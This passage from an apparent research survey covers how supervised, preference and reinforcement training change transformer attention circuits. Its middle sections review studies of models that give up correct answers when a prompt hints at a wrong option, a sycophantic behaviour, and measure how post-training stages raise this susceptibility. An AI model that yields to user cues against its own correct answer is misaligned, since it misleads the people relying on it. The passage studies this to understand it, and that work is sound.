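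| Wang, Hu and colleagues | heads and MLPs | arithmetic tasks, 2 to 4 epochs | no |

The studies that ran the old circuit in the trained model found that it still did most of the task. The other two found large changes in the effects of edges or in which edges belonged to the circuit. Both findings can be true of the same model, because an old circuit can keep working while its edges become stronger, weaker edges around it are replaced by others, or new components start to help.

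The size of the components also affects what counts as change. Suppose a name mover starts attending to a different word but still copies whatever it attends to. Its query and key matrices may have different effects, while its value and output matrices work as before. A circuit of matrices can show this partial change, whereas a circuit of whole heads shows only that the name mover is still there. However, Chen and colleagues combine all four kinds of matrix into one attention score. Separate scores would show whether SFT mainly changes which words heads attend to or what they copy.

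The comparison between attention and MLPs is uneven as well. Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so attention is divided into thousands of components and the MLPs into only 64. The circuit changes if a function moves from one head to another, but it may look the same if the function moves between two groups of neurons in the same MLP. This difference in resolution could explain some of the MLPs' apparent stability.

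Differences in task and training strength explain part of the remaining disagreement. The arithmetic models had to learn a task they could barely do, and some of the Mistral runs damaged abilities before rebuilding them. Vicuna, which Prakash and colleagues tested, learned from varied conversations, and its accuracy on their task hardly changed. Conversational training more closely resembles the training that name copying goes through when a developer makes an assistant.

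Later circuits guide training better than earlier ones, which is harder to reconcile with a purely unchanged circuit because it implies that some components became more important relative to others. It is unclear how far this applies to the main heads for IOI. Running Mistral's original IOI circuit in the IOI-trained model would show how much of the task the old components can still do. Recording whether each head raises or lowers the correct name's logit would also reveal changes in suppression that circuit distance can miss.

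## Checkpoints from each stage of two public training pipelines

The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training for two model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, so researchers can see which stage changed a circuit. Gupta and colleagues used both families to follow a circuit that makes a model give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They traced it from the base model to the final reinforcement learning stage. Its most important heads seem to copy an option from the prompt to the answer, much as name mover heads copy a name.

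### The two pipelines

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Lambert and colleagues released the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with the data and code for each stage. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues applied the same recipe to their own base models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and released the pretraining data as well. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists five checkpoints for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters: base, SFT, DPO and two from the final stage.

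Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so comparing two neighbouring checkpoints covers only one stage. However, each stage changes the data and objective and adds more training at the same time. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) therefore calls such comparisons observational and does not attribute the differences to any one training objective.

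The OLMo 2 base models may already show some effects of instruction data. Late in pretraining, Walsh and colleagues switched to a pool of higher-quality text that includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a large collection of instructions with answers.

### Hints toward a wrong answer

Gupta and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from existing tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each question had a plain version and a version with a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue was a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is B"), an invented earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example showing the same question with a wrong label.

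A model gives in if it answers correctly without the cue and chooses the cued option with it. Susceptibility also captures smaller shifts. For a cued option *X*, it is

$$\Delta p_X=p(X\mid\text{cue})-p(X\mid\text{no cue})$$

If a cue raises the probability of the wrong option from 10% to 35% while the right one stays at 60%, the right option is still more likely, but the model's susceptibility is 0.25.

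To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues took questions on which a model had given in to the cue and replaced one head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how often this restored the right answer, then patched the best eight together on other questions. The eight heads reversed 92% of the changed answers in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, all in their instruction-tuned versions. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the test questions had also been used to select the heads, so its figure may be slightly too high. The circuit was less compact in Qwen 2.5 14B, where the best eight heads reversed only 44% of the changes.

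The models mostly used the same heads for all four kinds of cue. When Gupta and colleagues selected heads without using one kind of cue, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes that cue caused in Llama and Gemma. Yet no single head was essential. In four of five models, removing the best head they found reduced giving in by at most one percentage point more than removing a random one. GPT-2 small's name movers are similarly redundant, but nobody has established whether self-repair causes the redundancy in these five models.

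Gupta and colleagues describe two kinds of head, readers and writers. Readers attend most often to the letter of the cued option. Writers have a large effect on the answer, but their strongest attention usually falls elsewhere. There is only weak evidence that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers, as the names suggest. Gupta and colleagues tested this path only in Gemma 2 2B, where the writers also passed on the effect of three randomly chosen heads. In several models, most readers had almost no effect when patched alone.

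Another problem with the definition of a reader is that a head may attend to the letter B because the model is already about to answer B. Even on prompts without a cue, the readers in the two pipelines attended most to a given wrong letter in 22% to 47% of cases when the model then chose it, compared with 4% when the model answered correctly. The interventions on heads and layers are therefore better evidence than the attention measurements.

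### Putting the base model's weights back

Restoring the base model's weights in these heads did little to reduce the tendency to follow cues, which suggests that post-training did not build the tendency into them. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. The model chose the cued option on 80% of a fixed set of questions before the change and on 81% to 82% afterwards. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. Copying the key and value weights also made little difference.

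The transplanted heads still take their input from the aligned model's residual stream, so the result shows only that the change in these weights does not make the assistant follow cues.

The reverse transplant, from the SFT model into the base model, suggests that most of what SFT changed for this task is in layers before the readers and writers, which are in layers 15 to 20 in Llama. In chat format, the Llama base model chose the cued option on 21% of the questions and answered only 3% correctly without a cue. Copying in just the MLPs of the SFT model's first two layers raised these figures to 57% and 22%. Copying all of the first 12 layers raised them to 90% and 72%, close to the SFT model's own 80% and 74%.

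Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, located another effect of post-training in a similar place. He asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Linear probes on the models' internal states could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average, and in the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, this change arose during SFT. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and found that the weights responsible were mainly in the early layers. On a second task, judging whether statements with negations are true, post-training improved the answers, mainly through changes to the middle layers.

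SFT also improved OLMo 2 7B's recall of information from its prompt more than DPO or RLVR did. *Decodable In-Context State* reports 194 failures in 400 attempts for the base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The step from base to SFT is therefore the most important one to test for a name-copying circuit. A researcher who compared only the DPO and RLVR checkpoints could easily miss an earlier change in the circuit.

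### How chat format makes an old mechanism look new

Gupta and colleagues show why testing assistants and their base models in chat format can mislead, even though assistants normally receive prompts that way. The table gives the share of questions on which each model gave in to the cue, counting only those that both the base model and its instruction-tuned version answered correctly without it.

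| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Base, chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, post-training seems to have created the tendency to give in in both Gemma models, Llama and OLMo 2. In plain text, however, the base versions of the Gemma models and Llama give in at least as often as the tuned versions. Only OLMo 2 gives in more after tuning in both formats, and its increase in plain text is no longer statistically significant when the researchers score written answers instead of the logits of the answer letters.

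The misleading result comes from the base models' poor performance in chat format. Four of the six answered only 11% to 16% of these questions correctly without a cue, which left few correct answers for a cue to overturn. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a more extreme case: the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. A base model's circuits may not receive their usual input when the prompt is in chat format.

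Very little training is enough to make the existing heads active in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the model with LoRA for 50 optimization steps on about 200 generic assistant examples without cues. In three runs with different examples, the model then chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the test questions. Patching the eight heads they had found in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the resulting changes, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Even training on 200 programming examples had a similar effect on behaviour, and the same eight heads accounted for 37% to 58% of it.

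Adding text to the prompt had part of the same effect without any training. Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before each question. As a control, they used the same eight exchanges without marking who was speaking.

| Llama 3.1 8B version and prompt | Correct without a cue | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 0.31 |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 0.06 |
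| Base, chat format after eight dialogue turns | 25% | 0.14 |
| Base, chat format after the same texts without roles | 14% | 0.04 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, chat format | 56% | 0.47 |

The dialogue turns made the base model more susceptible, but still far less so than the SFT model. On 41 questions that the base model answered correctly with both kinds of added text, it gave in on 19 after the dialogue and on none after the text without roles. In a separate test, patching three readers and three writers reversed about half of the changes that followed the dialogue turns, and the writers accounted for nearly all of the reversal.

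These findings weaken Chen, Ying and colleagues' evidence that opinion heads grew stronger in the instruction-tuned Llama, because only that model received chat prompts. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) has a better design because it tests base and aligned models in both formats. For IOI sentences, plain text is probably the fairest first test, because both kinds of model can read it. A chat-format test could then show whether the aligned model's name movers receive the same signals in ordinary use.

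### From DPO to the final checkpoint

RLVR is the final stage in both pipelines. Gupta and colleagues compared each final checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint it started from. The table gives the change in susceptibility in percentage points.

| Model | Mildly worded suggestions | Four standard cues | Two new kinds of cue | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +7.5 | +5.0 | +7.1 | +4.5 |
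| OLMo 2 7B | +7.4 | +5.3 | +3.6 | +11.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +1.5 | +0.9 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | +3.1 | +3.6 | – | – |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.1 | – | – | – |

Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests. All of these increases except the 0.9-point rise in OLMo 2 13B were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Confidence on the questions without cues did not change reliably, so lower confidence is unlikely to explain the increases.

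The 70B result is weak evidence about whether larger models respond differently. The relative change in the weights from the released RLVR update was 45 times smaller at that size than in the 8B model, so the 70B model would probably behave as before.

It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning caused the increases, because the final checkpoints had trained for longer and on different data, and Gupta and colleagues did not run a control that continued DPO for the same length of time. But the training recipe does matter. Meta's instruction-tuned model, which starts from the same base as Tülu 3 8B, was about 15 percentage points less susceptible than the final Tülu checkpoint.

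RLVR does not always make a model rely more on its prompt. *Decodable In-Context State* followed a version of OLMo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, although a probe showed no clear change in how well the information could be read from its internal states. Rewards for correct mathematics or code can evidently change how a model uses earlier text, even when that is not their purpose, so they could also change copying or copy suppression.

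### Swapping attention between two checkpoints

To find out how the final stage made cues more effective, Gupta and colleagues recorded the attention patterns of the DPO and final checkpoints on the same prompts. They then reran each checkpoint with the other's patterns in six middle layers just below the lowest reader, leaving its weights unchanged. These were layers 10 to 15 in Tülu 3 8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo 2 7B.

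Let *S(A)* be the susceptibility of checkpoint *A*, and *S(A←B)* its susceptibility when it uses *B*'s attention patterns. The share of the difference that the swap transfers is

$$M=\frac{S(A\leftarrow B)-S(A)}{S(B)-S(A)}$$

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means *A* became as susceptible as *B*. For suggested answers, *M* was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tülu 3, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo 2. The swaps did not reduce accuracy on questions without cues. The transferred effect is small in absolute terms because the stages differ in susceptibility by only a few percentage points.

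The patterns in layer 10 depend on what the donor computed in layers 0 to 9. A successful swap therefore shows that the difference between the stages passes through attention in these six layers, but it could have started in an earlier layer.

Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the six layers should transfer more than twice as much as any control set that excluded both those layers and the readers' layers. Tülu 3 failed this rule in the first set of controls because two random sets transferred between 63% and 74% of the difference. Both included layer 17, which contains the main writer head, and swapping that layer alone transferred 64% to 68%.

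Gupta and colleagues then tested 20 new random sets in each pipeline, also excluding the writer's layer, and all transferred less than 30%. This is good evidence that the effect passes through a limited part of the network. But they identified the role of layer 17 after seeing the first results and tested the new controls on the same questions, so the more precise account needs to be tested on new questions.

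Tests with two other kinds of cue had a similar problem. Three of the four cases had a measurable difference, and in those the six layers transferred 48% to 78% of it. In the first run, one Tülu control transferred 47%, above the preset limit of 30%. For a larger run, the researchers loosened the rule to require that at least 90% of the control results stay within the limit, and 45 of 48 did. Across the whole paper, they list 13 preset rules that their results did not meet. They kept the dates of the rules in their own project log, which outsiders cannot verify.

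The final stage could have changed where heads attend or what information they carry from there. Swapping only the heads' queries transferred 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo 2 and 46% to 50% in Tülu 3. Swapping only their values, which leaves the attention patterns alone, transferred 21% to 28% in OLMo 2 and 33% to 38% in Tülu 3. Changes in where heads attend explain more of the difference, but in Tülu 3 the information they carry also matters. These shares can overlap, so they need not add up to 100%.

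The main change was outside the readers themselves. In a larger separate test, Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the readers' attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint's. This moved about 36% of the difference in OLMo 2 and none in Tülu 3.

### Instructions that select a circuit

An instruction also changes which information in a prompt a model uses. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) examines how the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models represent instructions. Some of its tasks paired the same word with different instructions, such as to give an adjective's comparative form or its antonym.

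They took the model's internal state at the last token of the instruction and inserted it into a prompt that contained only the adjective and a filler token. The right answer moved up in the model's ranking, so the state at that one position contained much of the instruction. Inserting states from two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This held for the base model and the later checkpoints. A linear probe could also identify the task from these states with more than 98% accuracy at every checkpoint.

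In the 1B models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced paths from the instruction to the answer by following each head to the earlier token it attended to most. Different instructions mostly involved the same heads in the first layers but different heads in later ones. They conclude that the representation of an instruction acts as a circuit selector, meaning it determines which later heads process the rest of the prompt. In their account, a base model can already form this representation but needs instruction tuning to use it this way.

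The evidence for the first half of that claim is stronger. Bigoulaeva and colleagues support the second half partly by comparing lists of active heads, and these lists depend heavily on how they trace the paths. When they followed each head's two strongest attention links instead of one, the new list for the same model overlapped with the original by 0.81 to 0.91 in the first two layers but only 0.24 to 0.48 in the last two. Some of the differences between tasks or checkpoints in the late layers could therefore come from the tracing method. These overlaps also do not compare the base model directly with the SFT model.

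If instructions select later circuits, a name-copying circuit could remain intact in an assistant but stay inactive under some instructions. Similarly, the suppressing head L19H1 in GPT-2 medium went unused on Merullo and colleagues' Colored Objects task. A researcher would need to test more than one instruction before concluding that an assistant had lost its copy-suppression heads.

### From answer options to names

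*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link between the cue circuit and name movers. They studied models that change a correct answer after reading a persuasive but misleading passage. Head L17H24 had the largest effect in Llama 3 8B, and L18H19 was one of the main heads in OLMo 2 7B. Gupta and colleagues found that heads at the same positions mattered most for cues, although they used the slightly newer Llama 3.1.

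Sun and colleagues found that such a head copies whichever option it attends to. The four options have distinct representations before the head reads them, and the head's OV part carries these over almost unchanged. Persuasive text makes the head attend to a different option. Earlier heads cause this shift by changing a single direction in the options' representations. In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads similarly determine which name the name movers copy.

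None of these experiments used IOI sentences, so treating these heads as counterparts of name movers is an inference. The heads also act in the middle of the network and carry a choice between options, whereas name movers act near the end and directly raise the logit of a particular name. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that the earlier heads that carry a user's opinion score low on standard tests for induction and copying. Those heads would correspond more closely to S-inhibition heads.

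The circuit has limited importance outside multiple choice. When Gupta and colleagues asked open questions and stated a wrong answer in the prompt, patching the circuit reversed only 16% of the changed answers in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7% and 5% for the best random sets. Since the IOI task is also an open completion, the two circuits may not be closely similar.

OLMo 2 does have duplicate-token heads, another part of the IOI circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how its base models reuse labels from examples in the prompt. After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, the 1B model already repeated labels that had occurred twice, and this depended on 16 duplicate-token heads. Much later, between 315 and 839 billion tokens, it learned to withhold labels that had occurred only once. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in Pythia, where copying developed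 before suppression, though withholding a label may involve a different mechanism from that suppression.

The searches for cue-following heads could not reveal a change in copy suppression, because they ranked heads by how well patching them restored the right answer. A head that suppressed the cued option would have made the model less likely to choose it, so patching that head would not have restored the right answer.

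## Supervised, preference and reinforcement training from the same starting model

In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, each later training stage starts from a model that earlier stages have already changed. Training copies of one model in different ways compares the methods more directly. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained nine copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. They tested whether each copy answered from its prompt when the prompt contradicted what it had learned in training. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison covers only further training.

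### Nine ways to train one model

Gupta and Gupta first collected 1,089 facts that the starting model could complete from memory. Each test prompt states a false version of a fact and then begins the sentence again, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". The model can follow the prompt and answer "Rome", or follow its memory and answer "Paris". The score is the number of answers that follow the prompt divided by the number that follow either the prompt or memory.

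The last column of the table compares the eight attention heads that matter most for this behaviour before and after training.

| Training | Follows the prompt | Change (points) | Top heads shared with starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.8% | – | – |
| GRPO, reward for word overlap with the right answer | 56.9% | +1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stresses the evidence | 59.5% | +3.6 | 8 of 8 |
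| GRPO, extra reward for correct citations | 56.3% | +0.4 | not examined |
| GRPO, extra reward for answers that depend on the passage | 57.7% | +1.8 | not examined |
| GRPO, reward for the false answer in the passage | 56.6% | +0.8 | not examined |
| SFT without contradictions | 58.3% | +2.5 | 7 of 8 |
| SFT, mixture including contradictions | 60.2% | +4.4 | 7 of 8 |
| SFT, 78% contradictions | 62.0% | +6.2 | 7 of 8 |
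| DPO | 64.6% | +8.7 | 7 of 8 |

Across four random seeds, DPO produced an average gain of 9.2 points, and SFT with mostly contradictory passages produced 6.3. The two GRPO recipes that Gupta and Gupta repeated produced average gains of 0.6 and 1.7 points, neither distinguishable from zero. DPO raised the score from 58.6% to 96.4% on ConFiQA, the question set that supplied its training data.

These results do not rank the three methods in general, because the runs also differed in data and amount of training. Four of the five GRPO runs used ordinary questions whose passages did not contradict the model's memory. Those runs did improve the behavior they rewarded. With the plain overlap reward, the score for matching the right answer on such questions rose from 0.44 to 0.56. Data also mattered within SFT, where contradictory examples added 4.4 points over the control without them.

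The GRPO run that rewarded the false answer gained only 0.8 points. Gupta and Gupta found that 61% of training questions gave GRPO no signal, because all the sampled answers to a question received the same reward. A short round of SFT on 200 examples before GRPO made the model produce the passage's answer more often, but about 62% of questions still gave no signal, and GRPO added just 0.1 points. They cite other work in which reinforcement learning improved the use of evidence by rewarding it directly.

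### The same heads after different training

To find the heads behind this behaviour, Gupta and Gupta switched off each of the model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight with the largest effect. They repeated the search from scratch in six of the trained models. Two random lists of eight would share 0.2 heads on average, so an overlap of seven or eight is far more than expected by chance. In a 3-billion-parameter version of the model, all four trained models they searched had the same top eight heads as the starting model.

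Gupta and Gupta ran the same search on a factual recall task to control for heads that matter to nearly every task, and the two lists had no heads in common. Removing the eight contradiction heads lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on the contradiction task and by 0.35 on recall. Removing the recall heads lowered it by 6.79 on recall and by 1.90 on contradictions, so the separation was less clean in that direction.

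The overlap is least surprising for GRPO, which hardly changed the behaviour. For DPO and SFT, it is good evidence that the model kept using the same main heads while its answers changed. However, a list of eight heads can't show what happened to the other 328 or how strongly each of the eight acts.

Following the prompt here means repeating a word that has already occurred, so a copy-suppression head would work against the answer that DPO favors. Removing the eight listed heads makes the model much less likely to follow the prompt, so most of them must help it do so. DPO could therefore have weakened copy-suppression heads without changing the list. The eight heads also don't look like ordinary induction heads, although the test prompts repeat a sentence. Only one is among the ten strongest induction heads, and the two with the largest effects rank 188th and 333rd out of 336 in induction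 strength.

### A direction that existed before the training

Gupta and Gupta also looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates the two kinds of answer. In the starting model, they took the internal state *h* at the last token in layer 21 of 28 and calculated

$$d=\overline{h}_{\text{prompt}}-\overline{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

where the bars are averages over questions on which the model followed the prompt or its memory. Directions calculated in the same way from four trained models had cosine similarities of 0.915 to 0.984 with this one.

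They then added the starting model's direction to the internal state or subtracted it, and compared the result with a random direction of the same length. The table shows how often the model gave only the prompt's answer on ConFiQA questions.

| Model and change | Random direction | Starting model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, added | 46.0% | 56.9% |
| DPO, subtracted | 70.1% | 42.5% |
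| SFT with mostly contradictions, subtracted | 67.2% | 26.7% |

Gupta and Gupta interpret the lower two rows as removing the gains from training. But the starting model scored 46.7% on its own set of questions, and subtracting the direction left the SFT model about 20 points below that score. This suggests that the direction supports prompt-following in general, including the ability the model had before training. Subtracting it from the starting model would show how much of the drop is specific to the gains. The intervention was also large, at about half the typical length of the internal state. In the DPO model, it raised the share of answers that settled on neither option to 41%, compared with 27% for the random direction.

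Adding a smaller amount to the starting model is a cleaner test. It helped on 10.2% of questions and hurt on none, with little effect on general knowledge. The DPO model scored 75.9% on the same questions, so the share of DPO's gain that this reproduced is

$$\frac{56.9-46.7}{75.9-46.7}\approx 35\%$$

The other 65% must come from changes that one fixed push in one layer does not imitate.

During DPO, the score on ConFiQA rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first fifth of training, while the direction kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. DPO on GPT-2 medium also changed behaviour a great deal, with little visible change in the parts that researchers examined. In Gupta and Gupta's runs, the weights moved further in the SFT controls without contradictions than in the DPO runs, although DPO changed behaviour much more.

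### How much of a circuit reinforcement learning keeps

Several researchers have found that models forget less during reinforcement learning than during SFT. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* whether reinforcement learning also preserves more of a model's circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using SFT and a variant of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty.

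To find a circuit, they used pairs of chemistry questions that differ in one respect, such as the molecule. For every head *h* they learned a number $m_h$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the head's activations on the two questions:

$$\tilde a_h=(1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}}+m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}$$

The search rewards mixtures that make the model give the altered question's answer, penalizes using many heads, and gradually forces each $m_h$ to 0 or 1. Heads that end at 1 form the circuit. In the starting model, the search selected 297 of 576 heads (51.6%), so the method is not very selective.

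The RL model's circuit contained about 68% of those 297 heads and the SFT model's about 52%. The SFT figure is about 6 percentage points above chance, because the SFT model's circuit contained 46% of all the heads in the model, and a random selection of that size would retain about 46% of the original circuit.

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the new circuit | 265 (46.0%) | 296 (51.4%) |
| Share of the original circuit retained | 52% | 68% |
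| Share expected from a random selection of that size | 46% | 51% |
| Heads retained beyond chance | about 18 | about 49 |

The number of original heads in a randomly selected circuit would typically vary by about six, so both overlaps are probably greater than chance, but the SFT circuit resembles the original only slightly more than a random one would. The difference in circuit size also explains about a third of the gap between SFT and RL.

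There is no corresponding upper baseline, such as the overlap between two searches in the unchanged model. If that overlap were only 70%, RL would have preserved nearly everything the method can detect, and SFT would have changed less than its 52% overlap suggests.

The order of training further complicates the comparison. Rojas Nunez and colleagues write that they applied RL to the SFT model, not to a fresh copy of the starting model. If so, RL seems to have restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, and the result provides little evidence about what RL would do alone. But in their plot of the training runs, both methods start at 100% retention, with SFT ending at 59.0% and RL at 72.5%. Those figures are inconsistent with both this order and the other published percentages.

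They also found that the RL model's outputs had moved further from the starting model's in KL divergence, even though it kept more of the circuit. This would be a practical example of how the change in a model's outputs, which the KL penalty limits, can differ from the change in its internals. The evidence is indirect, since they describe measuring KL on tests of general abilities and the circuits on chemistry questions. The circuit results also do not directly explain forgetting, because the circuit belongs to the new task, not to the abilities that the model lost. All of these results come from one model and one training task.

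### Heads that appear during training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) counted the attention heads that training added to a circuit rather than those it removed. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT on written solutions and another with GRPO, both on the same collection of mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and recorded which heads were not in the starting model's circuit.

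SFT added many heads to the circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. About half of them appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training. GRPO added relatively few, and these came and went as the average reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues describe this as a search that adds heads and drops those that do not increase the reward. They also examined a released model distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. This model also had many new heads, and it kept about two-thirds of the heads in the starting model's circuit.

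The contrast between SFT and GRPO did not hold fully in a second model. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, GRPO added many more heads after step 500, spread over the early and middle layers, and the pattern came to resemble that of SFT. Park and colleagues suspect that GRPO had more to build because Llama was weaker at mathematics. If so, the number of new heads depends on how much the model has to learn as well as on the training method, and a familiar task such as name copying should gain few.

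A head can enter a circuit after training without implementing a new mechanism. Under GRPO, some heads could have entered or left the circuit because small changes in their scores moved them across the cutoff. Park and colleagues also used different text for the two models. For the starting model, the normal input was its own answer and the corrupted input was the reasoning model's answer. For the trained model, they swapped the two. Some heads may therefore have entered the circuit because the text changed.

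Switching heads off gave mixed results. In the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing a handful of the new heads lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the version with 7 billion parameters, removing new heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing about ten of the heads that SFT had added sharply lowered scores on every test, often to near zero. But every score also fell to zero when Park and colleagues removed heads belonging to a trivia-question circuit from the smaller distilled model. Such a collapse therefore shows that the model depends on the heads, but not that they are specific to reasoning.

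The GRPO heads are even harder to interpret. Strengthening one set of them by 30% in the starting model raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 56 to 60, but halving their strength also raised it, from 56 to 63.

These findings agree with those of Rojas Nunez and colleagues that SFT changed the list of heads more than reinforcement learning did, but SFT made the circuit smaller in one study and added heads to it in the other. The two studies used different rules for deciding how many components to keep, which alone could explain the disagreement. Gupta and Gupta found no such difference between training methods, perhaps because they compared only the eight most important heads. All three results would be compatible if the most important heads stay the same under every method and most of the changes occur among weaker ones.

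### Stronger and more even signals

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, scored all the connections between layers rather than looking for particular circuits. They compared four pairs of released models, each pair consisting of a model before and after a stage of reinforcement or preference training on mathematics. The scores estimate how much a model's loss on its own written solution would change if a connection were cut. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that both models in a pair solved, with solutions of similar length.

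They summarized the scores in three ways. Intensity is the average size of the scores:

$$\frac{1}{n\,n_o n_i}\sum_{k,o,i}\left|W^{(k)}_{oi}\right|$$

where $W^{(k)}_{oi}$ is the score of the connection from *o* to *i* on problem *k*. Information complexity is the entropy of the sizes, which is high when they are spread over many different values. Kurtosis is high when a few connections have scores far larger than the rest. The table shows the change in each measure on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the longest part of the solutions that Zhang and colleagues could analyse for each pair.

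| Model pair | Training | Intensity | Information complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | +13% | +136% | −38% |
| Mistral | PPO | +20% | +57% | −31% |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +15% | +65% | −27% |
| Qwen 2.5 | DPO | −1% | +12% | −14% |

After PPO and GRPO, signals generally became stronger and more evenly spread, with some exceptions when only a short piece of the solution was analysed. DPO also reduced kurtosis, but it barely changed intensity, and on other problem sets it often lowered information complexity.

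Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. PPO and GRPO train a model on varied answers it has just produced, whereas DPO mostly uses a fixed set of preference pairs. The comparison can't establish this, because only the Qwen 2.5 pair received DPO and none of the others started from the same model. In a further experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at two levels of sampling randomness. The less random run reached 51.2% on GSM8K and showed the expected internal changes more clearly, while the more random run stalled at about 36.5%. They take this as evidence that the internal changes cause the improvement, but both could equally result from training that worked better.

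In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements with their own training runs, starting from the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Theirs is one of the few results here on a model without earlier instruction tuning. Two runs used ordinary GRPO and two used a modified version they were proposing. They tested each run on mathematics, programming and logic. Intensity rose and kurtosis fell relative to the base model in all 12 comparisons, with and without a KL penalty.

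The increase in information complexity did not replicate. After ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty, information complexity fell from 0.271 to 0.008 on mathematics and from 0.255 to 0.015 on programming, and stayed about the same on logic, although the model had improved in all three areas. The claim that reinforcement learning makes activity stronger and less dominated by a few connections is therefore better supported than the claim that it makes activity more diverse.

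Intensity, information complexity and kurtosis depend on how large the scores are, not on which connections have them, so they cannot detect migration. All three would stay the same if training moved a job from one set of connections to another of equal strength. They are more informative about amplification. Doubling every score would double the intensity but leave the kurtosis unchanged, so the fall in kurtosis indicates that weaker connections grew proportionally more than the strongest ones. Zhang and colleagues also treated each layer's attention as a single unit, which hides any change in how its heads divide the work.

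Tan and colleagues raise a different objection, that a component can be very active without contributing to the improvement. They multiply each component's output by a factor $g_k$, normally 1, and measure how sensitive the model's success is to it:

$$C_{m,k}=\frac{1}{\ell_m}\,\frac{\partial \ell_m}{\partial g_k}$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the average log-probability of a correct answer on tasks of type *m*. The sign of $C_{m,k}$ would distinguish stronger copy suppression from stronger copying, which an average of absolute scores would count the same way. Tan and colleagues calculated $C_{m,k}$ only for whole attention and MLP layers, but the same formula works for a single head.

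### How close these runs come to RLHF

Very little of this training resembles InstructGPT's RLHF, which used a reward model fitted to human rankings. Gupta and Gupta's GRPO runs used automatically calculated rewards, mainly overlap with a reference answer. Rojas Nunez and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and Tan and colleagues checked answers with rules or test cases.

DPO introduced preference data in both Gupta and Gupta's experiment and the Qwen 2.5 pair that Zhang and colleagues examined. Neither paper says that people made the preference judgements. In both cases, the training concerned whether an answer was correct, either according to a passage or in mathematics, rather than how pleasant or repetitive a reply was.

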